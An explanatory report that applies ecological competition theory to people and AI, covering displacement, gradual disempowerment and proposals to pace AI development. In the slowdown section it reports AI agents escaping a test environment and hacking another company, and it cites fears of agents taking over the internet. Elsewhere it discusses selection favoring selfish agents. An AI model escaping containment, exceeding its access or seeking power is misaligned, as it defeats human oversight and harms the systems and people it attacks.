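A single experiment cannot show whether coexistence usually depends on large niche differences or on small fitness differences. In *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022) combined data from 29 papers on 953 pairs of species, including annual and perennial plants, phytoplankton, and bacteria and yeast.

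The original papers used different definitions, so Buche and colleagues converted the measurements to a common one. It uses three growth rates for each species $i$:

$$\mathcal{N}_i = \frac{r_i - \eta_i}{\mu_i - \eta_i}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_i = \frac{-\eta_i}{\mu_i - \eta_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the species' growth rate without competition, $r_i$ is its growth rate when rare among an established competitor, and $\eta_i$ is the growth rate it would have if niche differences had no effect. The species persists if its niche difference $\mathcal{N}_i$ is larger than its fitness difference $\mathcal{F}_i$.

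In the earlier Lotka-Volterra example, the overlap is 0.8 and the fitnesses are 1.2 and 1. If the weaker species grows at a rate of 1 without competition, it grows at 0.04 when rare and would decline at 0.2 without niche differences. Its niche difference is then 0.24/1.2, or 0.2, and its fitness difference is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. It persists because its niche difference is slightly larger than its fitness difference.

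The table gives the median values for species in the two groups of pairs.

| Predicted outcome | Niche difference | Fitness difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pair coexists | 0.864 | 0.362 |
| Pair does not coexist | 0.019 | 0.411 |

Coexisting pairs had much larger niche differences than the other pairs, but nearly the same fitness differences (P = 0.074). Nearly 80 percent of the pairs fell into two clusters, with niche differences close to 0 or close to 1. Neither organism type nor experimental method explained which cluster a pair belonged to. Buche and colleagues suggest either that some environments have room for only one successful strategy while others have room for many, or that the cluster near 0 consists of similar species that are excluding one another very slowly.

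In a typical pair that does not coexist, a modest equalizing mechanism would delay exclusion but not prevent it. With a niche difference of 0.019, the weaker species recovers when rare only if the fitness difference is below 0.019. Under the Lotka-Volterra equations, halving a fitness difference of 0.411 would slow the weaker species' decline when rare to about a third of its original rate, but the species would still disappear.

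Buche and colleagues compared predictions, not observed outcomes. $\mathcal{N}_i$ is larger than $\mathcal{F}_i$ exactly when a species grows from rarity, so they examined which of the two quantities distinguishes species that grow from those that do not. Many of the growth rates came from short experiments, and a disease or another slow process could change the outcome later. For 234 pairs, they also had to estimate the growth rate a species would have without niche differences by drawing random values from a plausible range.

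The choice of species may matter more. Most of the pairs came from species that already live together, so competition may have eliminated pairs with large fitness differences and little stabilization before anyone studied them. Buche and colleagues acknowledge this bias and cite studies of species without a shared history, in which fitness differences had more influence. They also warn that fitness differences could matter more in communities of many species, because theory predicts that these differences grow with the number of species while niche differences stay about the same.

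### Which results show delay and which show prevention?

If a weaker competitor declines more slowly, that is evidence that its exclusion is being delayed. If a species increases when rare, that is evidence that something prevents its exclusion. When an experiment shows only that both species were still present at the end, either explanation is possible.

| Experiment | Duration | Result | Evidence for |
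|---|---|---|---|
| Dybzinski and Tilman, six pairs with one better competitor | 11 years | More similar species took longer to exclude each other | Delay |
| Levine and HilleRisLambers | 2 generations | Species grew faster when rare, and diversity fell without that advantage | Prevention |
| Jewell and Bell | About 12 generations | Different starting mixes approached the same stable mix | Prevention |
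| Dybzinski and Tilman, two pairs with a trade-off | 11 years | Both species persisted | Either |
| *Regional Processes Mediate Ecological Selection and the Distribution of Plant Diversity* | 5 years | Weaker species spread when fewer seeds of the dominant grass arrived | Either |

The damselflies and the microbial communities that researchers followed for eight days are also undecided cases, because weak stabilization and slow drift would both leave the species together for far longer than anyone has watched them.

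Short experiments can detect large advantages but not small ones. If two species start with equal shares and one has an advantage of 10 percent per generation, the weaker species falls to about 23 percent after 12 generations. If the advantage is 1 percent, it falls only to 47 percent, and drift in a community of 2,500 individuals would typically change its share by more than those 3 percentage points.

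Researchers often bridge this gap with a model. For example, *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities* used experiments that lasted one generation to predict the long-term outcome of competition between two beetle species. Such predictions assume that the species will keep competing as they did during the experiment. None of the experiments here made the same two species more equal and then followed them until one disappeared.

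## Does the theory of competing species apply to people and AI?

Part of the theory applies wherever people and AI systems compete for the same limited resource, such as paid work or electricity. The less competitive side then gets a shrinking share unless it benefits from being scarce, and this conclusion does not depend on genes or biological descent. The predicted times to exclusion are harder to apply, because they depend on one side's advantage staying the same for generations, and the gap between people and AI changes from year to year.

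### Who has made the comparison?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection acts on any population that meets three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expected selection to favor selfish agents, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

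He also argued that AI is likely to become fitter than people. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, and a program can copy itself exactly, while a person takes nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise and educate it.

These claims concern two different contests. Selection among AI systems determines which kinds of AI spread, while competition between AI and people determines whether AI displaces people. Only the second resembles competition between two species, and the outcome of one does not determine the outcome of the other. For example, an obedient AI that does a job for half the price can displace people without being selfish in any ordinary sense.

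In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly displace people even if no AI seeks power. In their view, economies and states serve people largely because they need people's labor, taxes and cooperation. Once AI can replace that contribution more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not. People might grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or AI might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggled to meet basic needs.

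Others have borrowed from ecology directly. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Bardi applied Gause's exclusion principle to competition for land between people and AI. He thinks the competition is temporary, because AI will find better sources of energy in space and may leave most of the Earth to people. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Chakraborty (2026) and Lo and Zhao (2026) use coupled equations to model how people and AI might depend on each other.

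No published comparison seems to separate the fitness difference between people and AI from their niche difference, so the following mapping is this report's own. The closest is *Competitive Exclusion (Gause's Principle)*, an unsigned popular guide from You On AI Field Guide, which predicts that AI will displace people where the "efficiency differential" is large and the overlap nearly complete.

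### What would the ecological terms mean?

| Term in ecology | Meaning for people and AI |
|---|---|
| Individual | An hour of work, done by a person or by a fixed amount of computing power |
| Abundance | The hours of work of a given kind that each side does |
| Shared resource | Paying customers, electricity, land |
| Fitness difference | How much faster AI work would grow than human work if neither side gained anything from being scarce |
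| Niche overlap | How strongly human and AI work crowd each other out, compared with how strongly each crowds out more of itself |
| Advantage when rare | Whatever makes human work grow faster when little of it is left |
| Competitive exclusion | People no longer do any paid work of that kind |

Hours worked are a better measure than the number of people, because a translator who loses her job does not die, so exclusion from an occupation is much less serious than extinction. Anyone who wants to predict human extinction from this theory also has to explain how losing work, land or energy would reduce the population.

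The fitness difference between people and AI depends on law as well as price, speed and quality. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labor comes with minimum wages, safety standards and income taxes, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. A human and an AI that are equally good at a job could therefore still differ in fitness.

Whether human workers gain an advantage as they become rare depends on what customers want. If nobody cares who proofreads a manual, human proofreaders gain no advantage over AI as their numbers fall. If some audiences insist on live musicians, each remaining musician gets more bookings as others leave the profession. This preference is a stabilizing mechanism if musicians compete mainly with one another and AI-generated music competes mainly with other AI-generated music.

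One improvement in AI could change both niche overlap and the fitness ratio. Suppose an additional hour of AI work slows the growth of AI work by 1 unit and the growth of human work by 0.9 units, while an additional hour of human work slows the growth of human work by 1 unit and the growth of AI work by 0.4 units. Niche overlap is then 0.6, and AI is fitter by a ratio of 1.5. At that overlap, people can persist up to a ratio of 1.67, so they keep some of the work. If AI becomes a closer substitute and its effect on human work rises to 1.2 units, the overlap rises to 0.69 and the fitness ratio to 1.73. The limit falls to 1.44, which is below the fitness ratio, so AI displaces people completely.

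Hendrycks considered one possible niche difference, that AI systems would want people involved because varied groups make better decisions. He accepted that this may hold at first, but argued that once AI is better at every kind of thinking, adding people would help as little as adding toddlers to a jury, so the niche difference would shrink. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* gives the more hopeful example of bacteria, which survived the evolution of plants and animals partly by doing what they had always done and partly by moving into new places such as animals' guts. Their survival shows that a more complex competitor need not remove a simpler one, but it doesn't show whether people and AI would differ enough for both to last.

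A simulated labor market shows how hard the terms are to measure. In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI displaced workers at every price tested, even when it cost as much as a person. When AI was much cheaper, employers dismissed people. Near equal prices the dismissals stopped, but AI still displaced people by winning openings, so equal price did not make the two equally fit. AI ended up with about a third of the work in every case, which could reflect coexistence or something else in the model that capped AI's share. To find out whether human workers gained from being scarce, one would have to start the simulation with very few of them and see whether their numbers rose.

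### People decide which AI systems spread

In the Foresight Institute talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues against Hendrycks that AI systems, unlike species, have designers and customers. He compares the development of AI to the domestication of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. On this view, developers can likewise select for helpfulness, and AI is unlikely to become selfish or power-hungry even in a highly competitive race.

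Hendrycks had already argued that selection needs only Lewontin's three conditions. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes over time, has no term for genes. His example is web browsers. People designed every version of Internet Explorer, but it fell behind its rivals and users stopped choosing it. Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Competing firms and governments could select AI systems in the same way, by adopting whatever works best for them, even if no one wants the overall result.

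In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees that selection works as well in computers as in living things. The remaining disagreement is about how much control people have over it. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that he shares their view that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They answer that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh find it useful to distinguish settings where people act as breeders from open settings where AI systems evolve like an ecosystem, but think regulators need measurable thresholds to apply the distinction.

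The breeding analogy is a good answer to the claim that AI will become selfish, but a weaker one to the claim that AI will displace people, because breeders can prefer a docile animal that also does someone else's job. The coexistence condition depends only on how each side's growth responds to crowding, whether that growth comes from nature, breeding or companies' purchasing decisions.

How AI spreads affects the timing of any exclusion. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, a rare species grows in proportion to its numbers. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, justify the same assumption for AI by supposing that AI systems earn revenue that pays for more of them. But a company can install a program on all its computers in a week, so AI may go from rare to common much faster than the equations allow. People can also return to an occupation, much as seeds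 from the surrounding region can restore a species to a forest plot, but only while some people still have the skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace.

### The amount of work is not fixed

Hubbell's zero-sum assumption is reasonable for a full forest but not for an economy. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) argues that low-cost AI agents could raise the demand for labor in many industries, for instance by making it worthwhile to do tasks too small to justify hiring a person. It also warns that one agent with a better reputation could monopolize a market because, unlike a human worker, it can copy itself.

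When the total amount of work grows, people's share of it can fall while the amount they do rises. If AI work grows by 50 percent a year and human work by 1 percent, starting from equal amounts, people do only about 2 percent of the work after ten years, although they work 10 percent more hours. Similarly, both of Hardin's depositors would have grown richer forever if the bank had confiscated nothing.

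The theory can predict that people will lose relative influence without predicting that they will become poor. How far it applies depends on the resource, and its prediction is more serious for resources that are hard to expand. Land is the clearest case. Electricity may be another over shorter periods, since a data center and a town can both need the same supply before anyone can build another power station.

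### The gap changes every year

With a steady advantage of 1 percent a year, AI would take about 460 years to go from doing half of some kind of work to doing 99 percent of it. If the advantage started at 1 percent and rose by one percentage point every year, the same change would take about 29 years. Measuring today's advantage is therefore a poor way to predict how long the change will take.

However, the gap need not keep growing. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, the ecological estimates for a steady advantage would become more useful. A changing gap also weakens the test of growth when rare, because human work in an occupation could recover from scarcity this year but not five years later.

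### Planning, bargaining and force

Unlike plants, people can make agreements, and advanced AI systems might be able to as well. *Serious Games* (2025) suggests modeling conflicts between people and AI as a war of attrition, in which two players contest a resource until one gives up. How long each side persists depends on what the resource is worth to it and how much loss it can bear, and repeated contests could lead to conventions or agreements about sharing. Loewith's *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* (2025) proposes that the kind of relationship that forms, and who holds power in it, depends on how well each side can predict the other.

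Laws could change every coefficient in the equations, including in people's favor. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence the state. The coefficients would then favor whichever side was already ahead, which is the opposite of a stabilizing mechanism. This resembles the case in which niche overlap is greater than 1 and whichever species becomes common first keeps the other out.

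The theory of competing species fits the use of force least well. Its competition coefficients can represent a steady loss from conflict, but not a single decision that ends the contest. The theory would therefore not give a useful prediction for an AI that could seize power suddenly.

### When one side depends on the other

Competitors in the Lotka-Volterra equations only harm each other, whereas AI currently needs people to build and repair it, and people benefit from its work. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people to bees, which humans have reason to protect because pollination is hard to replace. The comparison is reassuring only while people supply something equally hard to replace.

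Lo and Zhao model that condition. Each AI system either spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on helping people or spends everything on copying itself. Occasionally, with probability $p$ in each AI generation, a failure strikes all systems of the same family at once. People can then restore some of them, and they restore helpful systems with probability $q$ and the others with probability $1-q$. A family that helps people bears a cost in normal times but is more likely to recover from a disaster. If people offer nothing except restoration, the share of helpful behavior that selection favors is

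$$f = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2q-1}\left[(1-q) + \frac{h_A}{h_H}\right]$$

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Here $h_A$ is AI's ability to restore itself and $h_H$ is people's ability to restore it.

With $p$ at 0.02 and $c$ at 0.05, selection favors helpful behavior 40 percent of the time if people never make mistakes and AI cannot restore itself. The figure falls to 28 percent if people reward the right systems only 90 percent of the time. If people make no mistakes but AI can restore itself 30 percent as well as people can, it falls to 11 percent. Helpful behavior disappears when AI can restore itself about 41 percent as well as people can.

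Some helpful AI behavior may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI makes the human population grow faster and that self-directed AI makes it shrink, with both effects increasing as AI becomes more abundant. If AI can outgrow people without their help, people survive only when the helpful share exceeds a threshold. One set of 1,000 simulated histories had the same starting conditions and differed only in when failures happened. In 52 percent of them, the human population grew enough to push the share past the threshold within ten human generations. In a pair of examples, people did better when more failures came early, because the failures slowed the growth of AI.

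The outcome changes if AI cannot recover from failures without people. A shrinking human population restores fewer AI systems, so AI collapses after the next failures and people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions AI cannot drive the human population to zero. AI's dependence on people therefore works like a stabilizing mechanism, since people do better once they are scarce. This protection lasts only until AI can maintain itself. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities are difficult to estimate.

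Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also found stable coexistence in a model in which people and AI benefit each other under governance. With too little or too much governance, the simulations could end in domination by one side or in weak benefits for both. The equations include governance as a stabilizing term, so the simulations show what would happen if institutions had that effect, but not whether they would. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a closer union, in which children's AI devices inherit algorithms from their parents' devices. Selection could then act on the person and the device as a pair, and the two would no longer be competitors in the usual sense.

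### Which results carry over?

| Ecological result | Does it hold for people and AI? |
|---|---|
| A weaker competitor with no advantage when rare loses its share | Yes, for a resource that both need and that cannot easily expand |
| Both persist if the fitness ratio is below the limit set by niche overlap | Only if the competition coefficients stay roughly constant and there are two competitors |
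| Halving the advantage roughly doubles the time to exclusion | Only if the advantage is steady |
| Drift eventually removes one of two equal competitors | In principle, but far too slowly to matter |

The second row assumes two competitors, but neither people nor AI is a single competitor. Several families of AI models compete with one another, as do firms that use different mixtures of people and AI. As with species, people might compete successfully with each kind of AI separately but lose to all of them together.

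Converting generations into years also depends on what counts as an AI generation. Hendrycks wrote that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, because a program can alter its own code within minutes. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which gives 25 to 120 per human generation. By their formula, a type of AI that starts a thousandth as common as its rival and grows 1 percent faster per generation needs at least 690 generations on average to catch up. That is about 14 human generations if each spans 50 AI generations, but it could be days at the speed Hendrycks describes.

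Of these results, drift matters least in practice, because it outweighs an advantage only when community size times the advantage is about 1 or less. Among eight billion individuals, the advantage would have to be smaller than about one part in eight billion, and no realistic difference between people and AI is that small. If one group made up half the community, drift would typically change its share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point per generation. Hubbell's neutral model therefore describes competition between people and AI poorly, even if they become nearly equal.

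That calculation assumes that individuals succeed or fail independently, as trees roughly do. Copies of an AI model do not, because they share weights (the numbers that training produces) and often data centers. A chance event can therefore affect many copies at once, just as a drought or insect outbreak can change the numbers of a common tree species faster than drift can. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of the world's AI systems, a flaw or court ruling that stopped one company's systems would remove a tenth of all AI work at once.

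## Would narrowing the gap between people and AI only buy time?

Narrowing the gap would only delay people's exclusion unless something also helps them recover once their share has become small. The length of the delay depends on whether the gap is still growing. If AI's advantage stays constant, halving it doubles the time people have, but if the advantage doubles every two years, halving it once adds only two years.

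Of the proposed measures, human enhancement and AI tools that raise human ability narrow the gap, while slowdowns and pauses slow its growth. Protected jobs, legal rights and reserved resources might give people an advantage when people are scarce, as a stabilizing mechanism does for a rare species.

### How long people have when the gap grows

Suppose people and AI start with equal amounts of some kind of work. AI's yearly growth advantage is $s$ at the start, and the advantage itself grows at the rate $g$, so after $t$ years it is $se^{gt}$. The ratio of human work to AI work shrinks at that rate. Let $L$ be the natural logarithm of the factor by which the ratio falls, which is about 6.9 for a thousandfold fall. Adding up the shrinkage over $T$ years gives

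$$\int_0^T s\,e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{s}{g}\left(e^{gT}-1\right) = L$$

and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gL}{s}\right)$$

As $g$ approaches zero, this becomes $L/s$, the time for a constant advantage. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| AI's yearly advantage at the start | How the advantage changes | Years until the ratio has fallen a thousandfold |
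|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stays constant | 690 |
| 0.5% | Stays constant | 1,380 |
| 1% | Doubles every two years | 16 |
| 0.5% | Doubles every two years | 18 |
| 1% | Doubles every four years | 28 |

Halving a growing gap adds little time because the gap soon regains its old size. An advantage of 0.5 percent that doubles every two years is back at 1 percent after two years, and people have lost almost nothing in the meantime. Even cutting the starting advantage to a tenth adds less than seven years. Halving the growth rate adds 12 years because every doubling then takes twice as long.

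Most of the loss comes late. In the 16-year case, people still do about 82 hours of work for every 100 hours of AI work after six years. That falls to 16 hours after 12 years and a tenth of an hour after 16. In the early years, an observer could easily mistake the decline for the slow one that a constant advantage would cause.

The timing of a pause therefore matters. A pause that only stops the gap from growing leaves people losing ground at the same rate as when the pause began. In the 16-year case, a two-year pause adds two years if it begins immediately, 1.4 years if it begins in year 12, and only 0.7 years if it begins in year 14, when AI's advantage is 128 percent a year.

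### Could people keep up?

Genetic selection, drugs and brain implants might all raise human ability, but they would take very different amounts of time to do so. A child born this year after genetic selection would need about 20 years to grow up and learn a job. By then, in the 16-year case, the ratio would have fallen a thousandfold and the gap would have doubled ten times.

Drugs and implants could help adults much sooner. But a single improvement, however large, narrows the gap only once. To stop the gap from growing, people would need a new improvement every few years, each as large as AI's progress over the same period. AI might speed up research on these improvements, but it would also speed up research on AI.

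If only some people can afford enhancement, they keep pace with AI for longer, and everyone else faces two stronger competitors, AI and the enhanced group, instead of one.

AI tools look more promising because they improve as AI does, so they could slow the growth of the gap. Suppose a report takes an hour, and AI can do everything except ten minutes of human judgment. A worker with the tool then produces six reports an hour instead of one. She benefits as AI gets better at the rest, as long as those ten minutes still need a person. Once AI can do that part too, an employer gains nothing by keeping her, however productive the tool had made her. Tools can therefore hide a growing gap until no part of the job needs a person.

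The same tools speed up the development of AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI tools doubled the growth rate of the gap in the invented example, people would have 16 years instead of 28.

### Proposals to slow AI down

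In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make AI improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wanted "the option to buy time" rather than a slowdown itself. Governments, companies and society could use that time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

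The signatories explained that no company would use that option alone because each company and each country is under intense pressure to keep up with its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar case for more time after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that society may need time to "harden" against what new models can do.

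Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

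He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

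Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used it to advance alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend). According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants the time to fix weaknesses in how companies monitor and contain their models, advance alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and improve testing. He also wants more time for public debate. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

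Most of this time is for preventing accidents and loss of control. Very little of it is for the slower process in which cheaper AI work replaces human work, although Amodei counts serious economic disruption among AI's risks. A year of testing could make AI much safer without changing whether people or AI get paid work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on November 30 with an outline for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. The speed limit would act directly on the growth of the gap by barring companies from using a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own. It also delayed pre-training, the first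 and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, and The Straits Times reports that this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much such waits would help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company builds a new model every six months, the gap doubles over four models, and all work on the next model stops during the wait.

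| Waiting period per model | Years until the ratio has fallen a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| 14 days | 17 |
| 60 days | 20 |
| 90 days | 22 |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the real effect would be smaller because developers can keep working with older models while they wait.

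### Objections to slowing down

A common objection is that a slowdown protects whoever is ahead. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy argued that if everyone stopped today, the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI and is, by his estimate, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected in particular to a slowdown that the companies arrange privately. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies made an illegal deal to slow AI down.

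This objection is about competition among developers. A freeze could make one company dominant and still give people more time before AI displaces them, so the objection matters more for how to design a slowdown than for whether it would delay displacement. The objection would be weaker if the limits applied only to the most advanced models, because smaller companies could then catch up.

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up with the United States, and that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". For people competing with AI, what matters is the pace of the fastest developer. If one country slows and another passes it, the gap between people and AI keeps growing almost as before. A slowdown by the leader helps only until the others catch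 up.

Amodei accepts much of this and wants tight controls on chip exports to preserve the American lead. NPR reports that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has instead proposed negotiating with China to freeze the training and release of new models. Both approaches depend on checking what the other side does. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei thinks agreements on dangerous uses and safety tests are more achievable than a worldwide slowdown, because secret development could shift the balance of power.

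Others object that these proposals are far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI promises great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation for that last belief and wants him to say whether he would favor a pause that included everyone.

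Some critics doubt that companies would keep to their own proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of what Amodei's essay describes. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that approving models case by case could endorse dangerous work, since nobody can reliably tell what a model might do. If they are right, a checkpoint could persuade the public that the danger is under control without slowing anything.

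A different objection is that a pause might never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends in the short run on investors' confidence. Once a pause broke the momentum, investment would stop and only the slow improvement of computer chips would remain. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long halt unlikely and compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out the flames on your clothes in case you never get warm again. Grace seems right that people would remember a technology this valuable. But wolajacy's point about investment suggests that a short pause could last longer than its supporters plan, which would give people more time but delay AI's benefits.

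### What would help people recover?

None of the measures so far would let people regain a share they had lost. The test is whether anything would make people's share of some kind of work or resource grow again once it had fallen to 1 percent.

The most common reason to expect that people will keep working is comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can solve 100 research problems or proofread 20 manuals, while a person can solve one problem or proofread two manuals. If people spend ten hours proofreading 20 manuals, they give up solving ten problems but free an hour in which the AI can solve 100, so more gets done when people do the proofreading.

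The principle shows that people have something to sell, but it does not set the price. Ten hours of human proofreading replace one hour of AI time, so no employer would pay a person more per hour than a tenth of what an AI hour costs. If an AI hour costs $300, the person can earn up to $30 an hour. If it costs $30, the limit is $3, which is too little to live on in many countries.

The dispute therefore depends on the price of AI time. Optimists expect it to stay high, because AI will always have more valuable things to do than proofread. Others reply that high prices give companies a reason to build more chips and power stations, until the price falls to roughly the cost of providing AI time. People and AI also both need resources such as land and electricity, so growing demand from AI could raise the cost of living while wages fall. A person could then gain from every trade and still be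 unable to pay the rent.

Comparative advantage fails the test in either case. If half the human proofreaders quit, the rest gain nothing from being scarcer, because they still cannot charge more than a tenth of the price of an AI hour without losing their customers to AI. But if human and AI work complement each other, so that AI output is worth more with a person involved, each remaining person becomes more valuable as others leave, and human work can recover. This lasts only as long as AI cannot supply the human part.

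A law that reserves jobs for people can make their numbers recover after a decline. If the law requires 10,000 human judges and retirements leave only 5,000, the courts must hire and raise pay until they fill the posts. But the law doesn't require more than 10,000, so if companies send most of their disputes to AI arbitrators, people will decide a shrinking share of all cases even though the courts keep their judges. To protect that share, a law would have to reserve a proportion of the work instead of a number of posts.

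Such a law also raises costs for every firm that obeys it, so a protected role is fragile unless the law covers all competing firms, including foreign ones. Customers who prefer people can protect the role without enforcement, but their preference may not last.

**Property.** Owning stakes in AI companies would let people's income grow along with AI, which makes it one of the simplest ways to share the gains. By itself, though, ordinary property is at best neutral in the ecological sense. A stake half as large earns half as much, so nothing helps a shrinking share recover. People's share also tends to shrink, because they must spend part of their returns on food and housing, while a company run by AI could reinvest nearly everything.

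Resources that nobody may sell are safer. If a law reserved a tenth of a country's land for people and forbade its sale, they would keep that tenth even when they ran short of money. This works best for resources whose supply cannot grow. A fixed amount of electricity would become a smaller and smaller share of an expanding supply.

A legal right not to be harmed protects what people have but doesn't increase their share. The right to vote is more useful, because citizens keep it even if their income collapses, and they could use it to demand a regular transfer of resources.

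Suppose that people hold a share $h$ of the electricity supply, that AI's growth advantage is $s$ a year, and that a law moves a fraction $\tau$ of AI's electricity to people each year. The share then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = (1-h)(\tau - s\,h)$$

If $\tau$ is smaller than $s$, the share settles at $\tau/s$, because it grows when it is below that level and shrinks when it is above. The next table uses an invented transfer of 1 percent a year.

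| AI's yearly advantage | Share at which people settle |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |

The transfer passes the test, because a share of 1 percent would grow in every row. But it depends on an outside source, a law, just as a forest plot depends on immigrants to return lost species. The companies whose political influence worries Kulveit and colleagues could press for the law's repeal just when people needed it most.

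### What could bought time achieve?

With the transfer in place, narrowing the gap permanently increases the share that people keep. Cutting AI's advantage from 10 percent to 5 percent doubles that share, from 10 to 20 percent. Without the transfer, the same cut would only double the time before people lost nearly everything. In the ecological models, too, a smaller fitness gap can turn exclusion into coexistence if some stabilization exists.

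A growing gap between people and AI undermines the protection that legal transfers give people. If AI's advantage doubles every two years, the share people move toward halves every two years unless the law transfers more and more to them. Stabilizing arrangements therefore also need a limit on the gap's growth, at least eventually.

The strongest argument for delay is that laws and institutions take years to build, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him on the same problem. Because of it, he wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislatures work.

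Suppose a country needs ten years to pass and enforce the 1 percent transfer, and AI's advantage starts at 1 percent and stops growing on the day the law takes effect. If the advantage doubles every two years until then, it reaches 32 percent, and people eventually settle at about 3 percent of the supply. If a slowdown makes it double only every four years, it reaches 5.7 percent, and people settle at about 18 percent. The slowdown lasts only ten years, but its benefit is permanent because it keeps the advantage smaller until the law can preserve people's larger share.

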